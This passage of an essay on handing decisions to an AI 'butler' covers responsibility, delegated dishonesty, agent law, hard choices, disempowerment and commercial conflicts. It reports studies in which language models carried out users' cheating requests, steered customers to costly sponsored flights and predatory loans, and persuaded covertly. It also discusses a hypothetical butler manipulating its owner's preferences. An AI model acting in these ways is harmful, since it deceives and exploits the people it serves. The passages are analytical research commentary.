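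One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as intended but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the operators relied on an indirect reading and wrongly concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made real mistakes, but the plant's designers had given them poor information and its managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

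Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But her job was to watch a machine that almost always drove well, a task Bainbridge had said people do badly.

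Experiments only partly support Elish's account. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than its human partner when both made errors, but Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers.

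Gwen could become a moral crumple zone even without a dramatic accident. The butler's log would show that she approved the payment at 2:14 p.m., but not that the request was the thirty-first that week and gave only a name and an amount. A record of approvals is useful for establishing who approved a payment, but it is poor evidence of who was in control.

### Asking for results without asking how

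An owner can also use the machine to avoid blame she deserves. The man who wanted a place in a gym class had not asked his agent to remove anyone from the waiting list. Other owners may prefer not to know how an agent gets its results.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which people rolled a die and earned as many cents as the number they reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it. The results were very similar in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

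| How people reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the lie. The last figure may overstate deliberate cheating, because people set the goal on a dial with seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest. Someone who set it one notch away may not have thought of that as lying. People could earn no more than 60 cents, so the study provides little evidence about larger frauds.

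Köbis and colleagues separately tested instructions in ordinary language, the kind Gwen gives her butler. About a quarter of people asked for some cheating, and in the die game they asked machines for it no more often than they asked humans. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out about 95% in the die game and about 60% in a game about evading tax. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. An explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating most, while general reminders to be honest worked less well.

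So Gwen loses a safeguard that human helpers provide. An accountant might refuse to invent a business expense, and the refusal would make her think about what she had asked for. If she tells the butler to get her tax bill as low as possible and deliberately doesn't ask how, she is at fault for what follows, because she chose not to know. She would do better to tell it not to claim anything without a receipt.

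### A savings app that caused overdrafts

Digit, a Californian savings app, automated part of step 6. For $5 a month, it analysed customers' bank accounts, decided how much each could spare, and moved the money into savings accounts held in its own name. According to NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action*, Digit promised to help people "save money without thinking about it". It also promised never to transfer more than they could afford, and to pay any overdraft fees it caused.

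Digit's transfers nevertheless regularly left customers overdrawn. According to JD Supra's summary of the allegations, the company knew that its algorithm sometimes used outdated or inaccurate information. For example, a customer might have paid the rent since the app last checked the balance. Digit estimated that about 1% to 2% of its users had overdrafts as a result, according to Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022).

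The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that enforces consumer finance law, found that Digit had received nearly 70,000 refund requests since 2017 and had often refused them. Until at least mid-2020, Digit refunded no more than two overdrafts per customer. It also rejected claims from people who had cancelled or disconnected their accounts because of an overdraft, and it kept a significant amount of the interest on customers' savings after promising not to.

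On 10 August 2022, the CFPB ordered Digit to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers whose claims the company had denied, according to the agency's *Hello Digit, LLC*. Digit also had to stop misrepresenting the tool. It accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

A failure rate of 1% to 2% of users is low enough for most customers to have had only good experiences. They had bought the app so that they wouldn't have to think about saving, and checking it would have defeated that purpose. The legal case rested on Digit's promises as well as the bad transfers. The CFPB found deception because Digit had guaranteed something it did not deliver. A more careful company could sell a similar algorithm, promise less and leave its customers to pay the bank's fees.

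### Contracts and payments made by software

American law mostly treats an AI agent as its user's tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. If Gwen's butler orders the rice from a shop's website, she will usually owe the money. Her private $150 limit probably won't help her against a shop that didn't know about it. The act lets people avoid the effects of some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, but it does not clearly cover mistakes made by their own program.

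The same principle applies to businesses. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Software cannot own money or appear in court, so courts look for a person or company behind it to hold responsible.

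Payments follow separate rules. Federal law limits what a bank customer can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers if she reports them promptly. But a transfer by someone to whom she gave her card or login generally counts as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Lawmakers wrote this rule with human users in mind, and how it applies to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is unsettled. Gwen has a much stronger claim if a criminal steals the butler's login than if the butler picks the wrong recipient.

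She might then try to recover the money from the seller. The contract may limit what the seller owes her, and American courts often refuse to let people sue over a defective product that has caused only financial loss. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly include software. They would cover a kitchen fire caused by a machine butler, but not purely financial losses such as an emptied savings account.

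## Decisions that should remain one's own

Checking, liability and blame matter because butlers make mistakes. Suppose Gwen's butler makes none, decides better than she does on every subject, and serves only her. Under the economists' rule, she should then delegate everything. If she still loses something by doing so, the loss must be in something other than the results.

Frank (2023), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risks of Infantilization*, describes a friend who consults a partner before every decision, from where to have lunch to which career to pursue. Many people would worry about this friend even if the partner always decided well. Frank's explanation is that people who never act on their own judgement stop trusting it, and lose a basis for self-respect. That may be true, but it is an objection to deferring on everything, and it doesn't show which decisions Gwen should keep. She could let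 the butler choose her husband and keep up her confidence by deciding everything else.

### When neither option is better

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, looks to the structure of a choice to determine whether people should make it themselves. High stakes don't settle the matter, since people already let software trade stocks and drive cars. Whether a decision is personal doesn't settle it either, since if one job really were the best for someone, it would be absurd to ignore that because the decision was personal.

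Kozlovski gives the example of choosing between working as a musician and working as an accountant, when only financial security and artistic pleasure matter. Accounting offers more financial security, and music offers more artistic pleasure. A person may think this through carefully and conclude that neither job is better overall.

It is tempting to say that the jobs must then be equally good. To test this, Kozlovski adds a slightly improved accounting job that pays another $500 a year. Let M be the job as a musician, A the original accounting job and A+ the better-paid one. The person may reasonably judge that:

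1. M is neither better nor worse than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than M.

If M and A were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than M. A+ would then be better than M, which contradicts the third judgement. So M is neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par" and calls a choice between them a *hard choice*. Chang (2017) explains in *Hard Choices* that they differ greatly in kind but lie in the same neighbourhood of value. A big enough change can still settle the matter, such as Kozlovski's example of an accounting job that takes only ten hours a week.

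A butler that gives every option a single score cannot represent these judgements. It has to give M and A the same score, because neither is better. But A+ must score higher than A, and therefore higher than M, so the butler will recommend accounting because of an extra $500. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, describes forcing a ranking on such options as a distortion of values. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify these cases. This limit applies to one kind of design. A language model can state in words that neither job is better, though it may not do so when it should.

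A serious alternative explanation is that one career may really be better, but the person can't tell which, and $500 is too little to outweigh that uncertainty. In that case, a butler that knew how thousands of similar people had fared might be able to tell which career is better, and Gwen would be wise to ask it.

Chang replies with the example of choosing a dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't prefer the pie with cream to the sorbet. You lack no information, because you are the authority on what tastes better to you right now. This reply is good for desserts but less secure for careers, because people don't know how a career will turn out. Chang accepts this ignorance but denies that it is what makes the choice hard. Some other philosophers think that "better" is vague in such cases.

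Gwen can't tell by looking inward which explanation fits her choice about the job in the other city. She can let the butler collect the facts first, then see whether the choice is still hard.

### Committing and drifting

According to Chang, a person can settle a hard choice by *committing*, which means putting herself behind some feature of one option. This creates a new reason. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives the example of choosing a partner. Harry may be on a par with Tom and Dick until you commit to him, and your commitment makes him a better partner for you than the other two.

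Kozlovski compares people making ordinary decisions to detectives, who look for the right answer, and people making hard choices to authors, who write the next line of their own story. The case against delegating a hard choice then runs as follows:

1. Before the person chooses, neither option is the right one.
2. By committing to one, she makes it right for her and partly settles what kind of person she will be.
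3. Nobody else can make that commitment for her.
4. So if she delegates the choice, she gives up some of the authorship of her life.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) support the third step, arguing that fully autonomous robots lack the power to create reasons by committing to an option. This also explains why the butler's superior judgement doesn't help, since judgement finds the better option and here no option is better.

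The conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because Chang thinks that people can also rationally *drift*. A drifter chooses an option without committing to it, perhaps because it is safe or will please her parents. Chang says law schools are full of drifters. They do not act against their reasons, because those reasons favoured neither option. If Gwen marries Martin because the butler approved, she is not irrational either. She has missed a chance to commit, but someone who values authorship less than Kozlovski does may not mind.

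The argument also applies to too many choices. Chang says that choices of hairstyle, dessert or toaster can be hard in the same sense. Thursday's omelette and curry may well be on a par, but Gwen surely needn't treat every dinner as part of her life story. She also needs a view about which choices matter to who she is. A keen cook, for example, might care about dinner but be happy to live in either city.

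In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes machines' help with decisions about careers, marriage and children, and accepts that some machines will decide for people. But Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and hand them back. A butler built this way would ask Gwen about few things, mostly those where her answer makes a difference that its own could not.

### Could the butler commit for her?

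The butler has watched Gwen for six years and might know her commitments well enough to apply them. There is some evidence that machines can do this. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore trained an AI agent to speak for them about resuscitation. Each person considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in dispute. The agent's choice matched the person's in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%).

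Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. But the agent had an easier task, because the situations were imaginary and people had just given it their preferences. An agent given no information about them might also have scored well, if most people want resuscitation after an infection and refuse it when they are close to death.

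Even a perfect score would show only that the agent can apply values a person already holds. That ability is very useful when the person is unconscious, and it may be enough for some of Gwen's decisions. If she settled long ago that Owen's schooling comes before her career, and the new city has worse schools, the butler can work out that she would choose to stay.

Marrying Martin is different if Gwen has not yet committed to him. Suppose the butler predicts with 95% confidence that she will. A close friend might predict the same but could not accept Martin's proposal for her. Chang adds that people can withdraw a commitment at any moment, as when they get cold feet. The butler's records show what Gwen stood for until yesterday, and she may have changed her mind since.

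Alternatively, Gwen could have the butler toss a coin. Chang argues that a coin is fine when the options are equally good, but that the difficulty of a choice never by itself justifies using one, because the options in a hard choice differ in ways that matter. Chang treats reasons outside the choice, such as saving time, separately. Gwen may decide that another month of agonising isn't worth it and agree to accept whatever the coin shows. Using the coin is then her own decision. She can also commit to the result afterwards, as some couples who met through their families' arrangements have committed to their marriage as fully as anyone who chose alone.

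If Gwen can make the result of a coin toss her own choice, she can do the same with the butler's choice, but she may not realise that she still has to. A coin toss gives no reasons, so she would know that only her agreement to it had settled the matter. If the butler announces that marrying Martin scores 71 and staying single scores 64, she may believe she has learned a fact. The butler would serve her better by telling her that the considerations don't settle the question.

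### Acts that someone has to do in person

Some acts lose much of their value when delegated, even if they involve no hard choice. Danaher borrows the philosopher Michael Sandel's example of a best man who pays someone to write his wedding speech. The speech may get more laughs, but the groom wanted words from his friend.

Danaher finds a similar thought in the work of Evan Selinger, a critic of apps that send affectionate messages automatically. Such a message can be valuable because the sender is thinking of you at that moment. A text confirming a safe arrival only needs to be true, so automating it loses nothing. By this test, the butler can confirm the dentist's appointment, but birthday wishes to Carys are a poor thing to delegate. Carys would like to know that her sister remembered, and the message suggests that she did.

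This loss falls partly on Carys, who never agreed to the arrangement. So Gwen can't settle the matter by deciding that she doesn't mind.

Danaher thinks automatic messages can be sincere. He might dictate three affectionate texts on Monday for his partner to receive during the week, and mean all of them. He also points out that people often act without thinking, as when they answer "I love you" out of habit. Anyone who objects to automatic messages has to explain why the habit is better, or object to both. Danaher suggests taking part in person at least some of the time. Gwen could leave the school's routine forms to the butler and write to Carys herself.

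### More agency, less autonomy

Danaher is fairly relaxed about autonomy too. He takes three conditions for autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz: a person must choose for reasons she can understand, have an adequate range of worthwhile options, and be free from coercion and manipulation.

An assistant can help with the second condition by narrowing the options, since having too many can leave people unable to choose. On the first condition, Gwen may not follow the butler's reasoning about pension funds, but she can understand her own reasons for trusting it. Danaher sees a serious problem only when people defer so automatically that they no longer consider whether to. Gwen deferred this way on the evening she turned down the job. Whether the butler could manipulate her depends largely on whose interests it serves.

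Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, is more worried, but doesn't recommend doing without AI. Modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle, and someone who refuses help may become ineffective and so lose agency, especially when competitors accept it. Someone who accepts help risks the loss of autonomy Koralus warned about in the Oxford lecture, which the paper calls "autocomplete for life".

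Danaher answers such worries by saying that nobody's preferences are entirely their own, since culture and upbringing have always shaped them. This is true, but it doesn't address Koralus's point that people discover what they value partly by making decisions. If Gwen had spent a weekend in the other city, she might have found that she badly wanted to leave home, or that she couldn't bear to. Instead, she saw a comparison of salaries, schools and house prices. The butler then inferred from her refusal that she prefers to stay, and will probably show her fewer such offers. Her choices and its model of her can keep reinforcing each other even if both are wrong.

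Koralus wants AI to help people think by asking them Socratic questions, while still keeping complexity manageable. A butler that did this might have asked Gwen what she would miss most about her present job. But answering its questions would take up more of her evening, and she bought the butler to save time.

### Trusting a machine's moral judgement

Gwen's decisions also affect other people. Suppose a colleague at the hospital has been skipping safety checks, and Gwen asks the butler whether she should report him.

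In Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh defends outsourcing moral questions to other people, and says he does it systematically. Nobody has time to work out a sound position on diet, the environment, fair trade and everything else, so he relies on people who know more than he does, have thought for longer and broadly share his outlook. Now and then he examines their reasoning to check that he agrees. He expects that nine times out of ten they will decide at least as well as he would under ideal conditions.

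It may be reasonable to hesitate to trust a machine even if it does as well as a human or better 99.99% of the time. Sensible people make mistakes within limits, and others can often anticipate them, but a machine's rare mistakes may be bizarre. For example, two simple pricing programs reacted to each other until a book about flies was priced at $23 million. A machine's reasoning also becomes harder to check as its methods grow more complicated.

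By his figures, the human advisers fall short once in ten decisions and the machine once in 10,000, so the advisers are the safer choice only if the machine's average mistake is more than a thousand times as harmful as theirs. A difference that large is unlikely for most of Gwen's moral questions. She can also ignore an absurd answer, as long as she reads it before acting. The concern about rare but very harmful mistakes is stronger for machines that act immediately, or that give the same bad advice to millions of people. One reader objected that people can be spiteful and unpredictable too, while programmers can correct a faulty program.

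Gwen needs more than accurate advice, however. If she reports her colleague, he may ask her why, and she owes him an answer. "The butler advised it" would be a poor one even if the advice was right. She can take the butler's view seriously, but she must also understand the case well enough to defend her decision, so she has reason to ask the butler for arguments as well as a verdict.

### Binding oneself

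Giving up a decision can be an exercise of self-government as well as a loss of it. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders.

The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi applied the same idea to pensions in a plan called *Save More Tomorrow*, and published the results in 2004. Many employees want to save more but never start. The plan lets them agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension, so their take-home pay doesn't fall. They can leave at any time.

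At the first company to try the plan, a financial adviser met 286 employees. The adviser told most of those who could afford to save more to raise their contributions at once, typically by five percentage points of pay. Only 79 accepted. The adviser then offered the plan to the other 207, and 162 of them (78%) joined. Their contributions rose by three percentage points with each pay rise. After four pay rises, 80% were still in the plan. Over 40 months, the average contribution among those who joined rose from 3.5% of pay to 13.6%. On a salary of $40,000, that is an increase from $1,400 a year to $5,440. Among those who had accepted the adviser's original recommendation, the average rose from 4.4% to about 9%.

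Employees chose whether to join, so comparing the groups doesn't isolate the effect of the plan. But the people who joined had just declined to save more immediately, so they probably wouldn't have reached 13.6% without help.

The plan made a repeated decision for them, but it is hard to see this as a loss of autonomy. They already wanted to save, and the plan carried out that wish. They could also understand the plan and cancel it. Gwen's step 6 could work like this if she set the goal and a simple rule for reaching it. Koralus would still warn her that people who never think about their pensions may be slow to react when circumstances change.

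Step 7 is less like Odysseus's case, because he already knew what he wanted when he arranged for others to hold him to it, whereas Gwen asked the butler what to want. She could instead bind herself in a way that protects her judgement, by telling the butler never to send an answer to a job offer on the day it arrives.

### Independence with help

The disability rights movement challenged the fear of dependence in a different way. Ed Roberts, whom polio had left paralysed from the neck down, slept in an iron lung while studying at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1960s. In 1972, he and other disabled activists set up a Center for Independent Living in the city. They defined independence as control over one's own life, including the help one receives, whereas rehabilitation services had tended to measure it by the tasks a person could do unaided, such as washing and dressing.

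A familiar example in the independent living movement compares two people. One takes two hours to dress alone and is then too tired to go out. The other dresses in fifteen minutes with an assistant and goes to work. By the movement's definition, the second person is more independent, as long as she chooses the assistant, directs the work and can dismiss them.

This definition is a good answer to anyone who thinks Gwen became less independent as soon as she stopped cooking. Needing help is ordinary, and people who can manage without a particular kind of help easily mistake their luck for a virtue. By this definition, the first five steps may leave her as independent as before, since she sets the limits and can tell the butler to do things differently.

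But the same definition counts against the later steps. A personal assistant carries out decisions, but by step 6 Gwen could not say which funds held her money, and at step 7 she was following the butler's directions. To be in control, she must therefore understand enough to know which orders to give, as well as have formal permission to give them.

A person who needs help with a decision can still make it themselves. In *supported decision-making*, developed especially for people with intellectual disabilities, a supporter explains the options and helps the person express what they want, but the person makes the choice. The butler could give Gwen that kind of help with the question about Martin.

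### What people hand over in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) was the first large study of how such decisions appear in conversations with an AI. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude models sorted and rated the conversations to protect privacy. Sharma and McCain were both at Anthropic when the study appeared.

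The study defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to someone doesn't by itself count as disempowerment, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's deepest values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, on a four-level scale. Two parts of it are directly relevant to step 7.

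| Level | Value judgements | Decisions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify their own values | The user stays in charge, and the AI helps only with low-stakes or technical tasks |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion | The user asks for input, sometimes on minor decisions, but keeps authority |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions |
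| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Gwen would probably count as severe on the second measure, however content she was.

Severe cases were rare. Both kinds in the table occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of conversations about health, compared with under 1% for software development. The overall rates are low partly because software makes up around 40% of use.

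People most often handed over decisions and actions in their personal relationships, followed by their careers. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before replying, then came back for the next message. Others asked Claude to judge a partner's character and ended the relationship based on its answer. The most dependent users asked Claude for direction before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first.

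Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had actually acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Typically, someone had sent a message Claude drafted, then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. This is the same loss as in the best man's speech, except that the senders noticed it themselves.

Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations using a separate set of more than 500,000 that people had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, but the share fell well below average when the transcript showed that someone had acted against their values. So people tend to like handing over a decision at the time and to dislike it once they recognise a bad result. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may also reflect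 a lasting wish to defer. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

The rates are per conversation rather than per person. If a small group of users accounts for most of the severe cases, few people are affected but each is affected often. The ratings are also rough. Claude's rating fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones. And since the study looked at each conversation separately, it could miss people who regretted a decision later and never mentioned it to Claude.

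A transcript of Gwen's question about Martin would show that she asked for an answer, got one and thanked the butler, but it might not show whether she handed over the decision. She may have made up her mind weeks earlier and wanted encouragement, or she may have had no view and let the butler decide.

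## Whom the butler serves and whether it can be dismissed

A butler could understand Gwen perfectly and still serve somebody else's interests. In the grocery example, the butler's bias b was fixed at $5 a week. In practice, the bias depends on how the provider makes money, and it can grow after Gwen comes to rely on the butler.

### Who pays for the butler

Carrigan, in *Who will pay for your digital butler?*, argues that such an assistant costs so much to run that its only plausible business model is to exploit its users' personal data. This is too pessimistic, since many people pay for AI services directly, but paying does not guarantee that the assistant serves only the user. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that by May 2026 ChatGPT could show labelled ads below its answers to users of Go, a cheap paid plan, as well as to free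 users.

Commissions create a more direct conflict. Shopping sites that charge sellers a share of the price earn more when customers buy more expensive versions of the same product, as *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out. If a butler's maker took 10% of every sale, it would earn $12 on a $120 food order and $15 on a $150 one. Amazon has this kind of conflict with Alexa for Shopping, an agent it launched in May 2026. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, according to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026).

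Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how language models handle such conflicts. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and asked them to favour certain airlines, without strictly requiring it. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it in 28% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in 83%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71% of the time.

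Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, so their results show what models do when a company wants to steer its customers, but not how many companies want to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with 12 models and found that a customer's short request for a comparison table removed the effect in all of them, although harmful products remained a problem. The request helps only customers who are still choosing, so it wouldn't help Gwen at step 2, where her butler orders first and tells her afterwards.

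Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied the effect on customers by having 2,012 regular e-book readers each pick a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score below is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero.

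| How readers shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. But the experiment does not show that the readers ended up with worse books, because sponsorship was assigned at random. The readers were also about as willing as the search engine's users to keep their book rather than swap it for a dollar.

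A provider can also profit when people use its agent more. Wheeler and colleagues note that a competent agent may still serve its provider's interest in engagement, and *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) lists the exploitation of emotional dependence among the risks of AI assistants. The ratings of Claude conversations suggest that people like handing over decisions at the time, so a company that trained its butler to earn good ratings might, without meaning to, produce one that encourages Gwen to ask it about everything.

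### The Jeeves problem

A butler could also serve its own targets by changing what Gwen wants. In *Jeeves Problem*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, Miller imagines wealthy people whose AI servants manage their affairs. Each master and servant compete with other such pairs, and a pair may do better if the servant manipulates its master's choices, especially about how much to consume. The name recalls P. G. Wodehouse's valet Jeeves, who steers his employer away from unsuitable fiancées and clothes.

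Suppose Gwen's butler is designed to make her savings grow as fast as possible. It can look for better investments, but it may achieve more by getting her to spend less. If it persuades her that she never much liked holidays, and she saves an extra $3,000 a year at 5% interest, she will have about $99,000 more after 20 years and might well thank the butler for it.

The economists' rule can't detect this, because it measures only the gap, b, between the butler's choice and the best one for Gwen. If "best" means what she wants, the butler can reduce b to zero either by changing its own behaviour or by changing what she wants.

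Influence of this kind isn't always bad. The *Save More Tomorrow* pension plan also changed how much people saved, but with their agreement. The case of the e-book readers is harder to judge. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. The chatbot may have found them books they liked or made them like the books.

### Agents that shop and bargain

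Even a butler with no conflict of interest has to deal with sellers, who can learn how it chooses. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had three AI models choose from pages of eight products in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* All three favoured the top row, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. When otherwise identical products differed slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time.

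The models tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored. They may therefore resist outside advertisers better than they resist the company that runs them, though Wu and colleagues mostly tested other models. But sellers can influence them without buying ads. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to shopping agents, the product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents favoured the first proposal they received.

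The seller may also have an agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used the same strong model, buyers with a weaker model paid about 1% to 2% more, or up to about $600 on a $30,000 car, and sellers with a weaker model received about 7% to 14% less.

The agents also bargained less hard when their owners had more to spend. Some revealed a generous budget to the seller and then paid more than the list price. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, agents also tended to get worse deals for people who seemed able to pay more. A butler that manages Gwen's savings has records showing exactly what she can afford.

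The models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment are now well out of date, but *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found similar exploitation among newer models, along with biases that persisted as models improved.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market but honoured the deals in only one, where every agent used the strong model Opus 4.5. The agents in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38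 with Haiku.

People barely noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Some may have sensed a difference, but the group is too small to tell. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices, so Gwen probably couldn't make up for a weak butler by telling it to be tougher.

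None of these experiments compared the agents with their owners. If Gwen hates haggling, even a weak butler may get her a better price than she would get on her own, though she wouldn't know how much better a stronger one would have done.

### When leaving costs more than staying

The rule for delegating, |b| < σ, compares the butler's bias with Gwen's typical error at one moment, but both can change. The numbers below are invented, and no study has shown that people lose this much skill.

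| | At purchase | Years later |
|---|---|---|
| Gwen's typical error, σ | $20 | $60 |
| Loss if she decides, σ² | 400 | 3,600 |
| Butler's weekly overspending, b | $5 | $50 |
| Loss if the butler decides, b² | 25 | 2,500 |

Years later, the butler wastes $50 a week, or $2,600 a year. The loss of $2,500 is more than six times what her own decisions used to cost her. But she is out of practice, and deciding for herself would now cost $3,600. Under the rule, she should still keep the butler, although she would be better off today if she had never bought it and had stayed in practice.

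This gives harmful dependence an exact form. Let σ₀ be the error Gwen would make today if she had stayed in practice. Let σₜ be the error she would actually make, and bₜ the butler's bias today. She is harmfully dependent when

σ₀ < |bₜ| < σₜ.

The first inequality means the butler has left her worse off than she would have been without it. The second means dismissing it would make things even worse, at least for now. If it overspent by $15 a week, she would be dependent but not harmed, while at $70 she should dismiss it at once. The formula covers only her results, so it would not identify a butler that spends her money well but leaves her less in charge of her life.

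The trap is more serious the more slowly she relearns. Suppose she dismisses the butler and her error falls by $5 a week. She does worse than the butler for two weeks, equally well in the third and better from the fourth. By the end of the sixth week, she has more than made up for the early losses. If her error falls by only $5 a year, she doesn't come out ahead until the sixth year. Buying food is probably closer to the first case, and managing investments to the second.

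The model also suggests why the bias might grow. The provider can now let the butler overspend by almost $60 a week, up from $20, before Gwen would do better alone. Other obstacles to leaving raise the limit further. If they counted for 1,300 a week on the same scale, the limit would be $70, since 3,600 + 1,300 = 70². So a provider could raise its commission gradually without giving her a reason to leave.

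Competition could prevent this. If Gwen could easily switch to a rival butler that overspends by $5, her lost skill would not force her to keep the old one.

### What Gwen would lose by leaving

*Exit cost* is the burden Gwen would bear if she dismissed the butler and managed without it. She would also bear some of this burden if she switched to a rival.

| Part of the cost | In Gwen's house | Would moving her data help? |
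|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | She no longer knows what a week's food should cost | No |
| Lost records | Only the butler has the receipts and insurance letters | Yes, if the copy is complete |
| Data that cannot be moved | It has learned the family's tastes over six years | Only if the provider releases what it has inferred |
| Accounts in its control | It holds the passwords and receives the bank's security codes | No, she needs access of her own |
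| Vanished habits | She no longer opens the post or checks her balance | No |

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that an agent is harder to leave than an ordinary website because of what it learns about its user. After several years, it can serve that user much better than a new agent could. They also warn that companies may design their systems to work best with their own agents.

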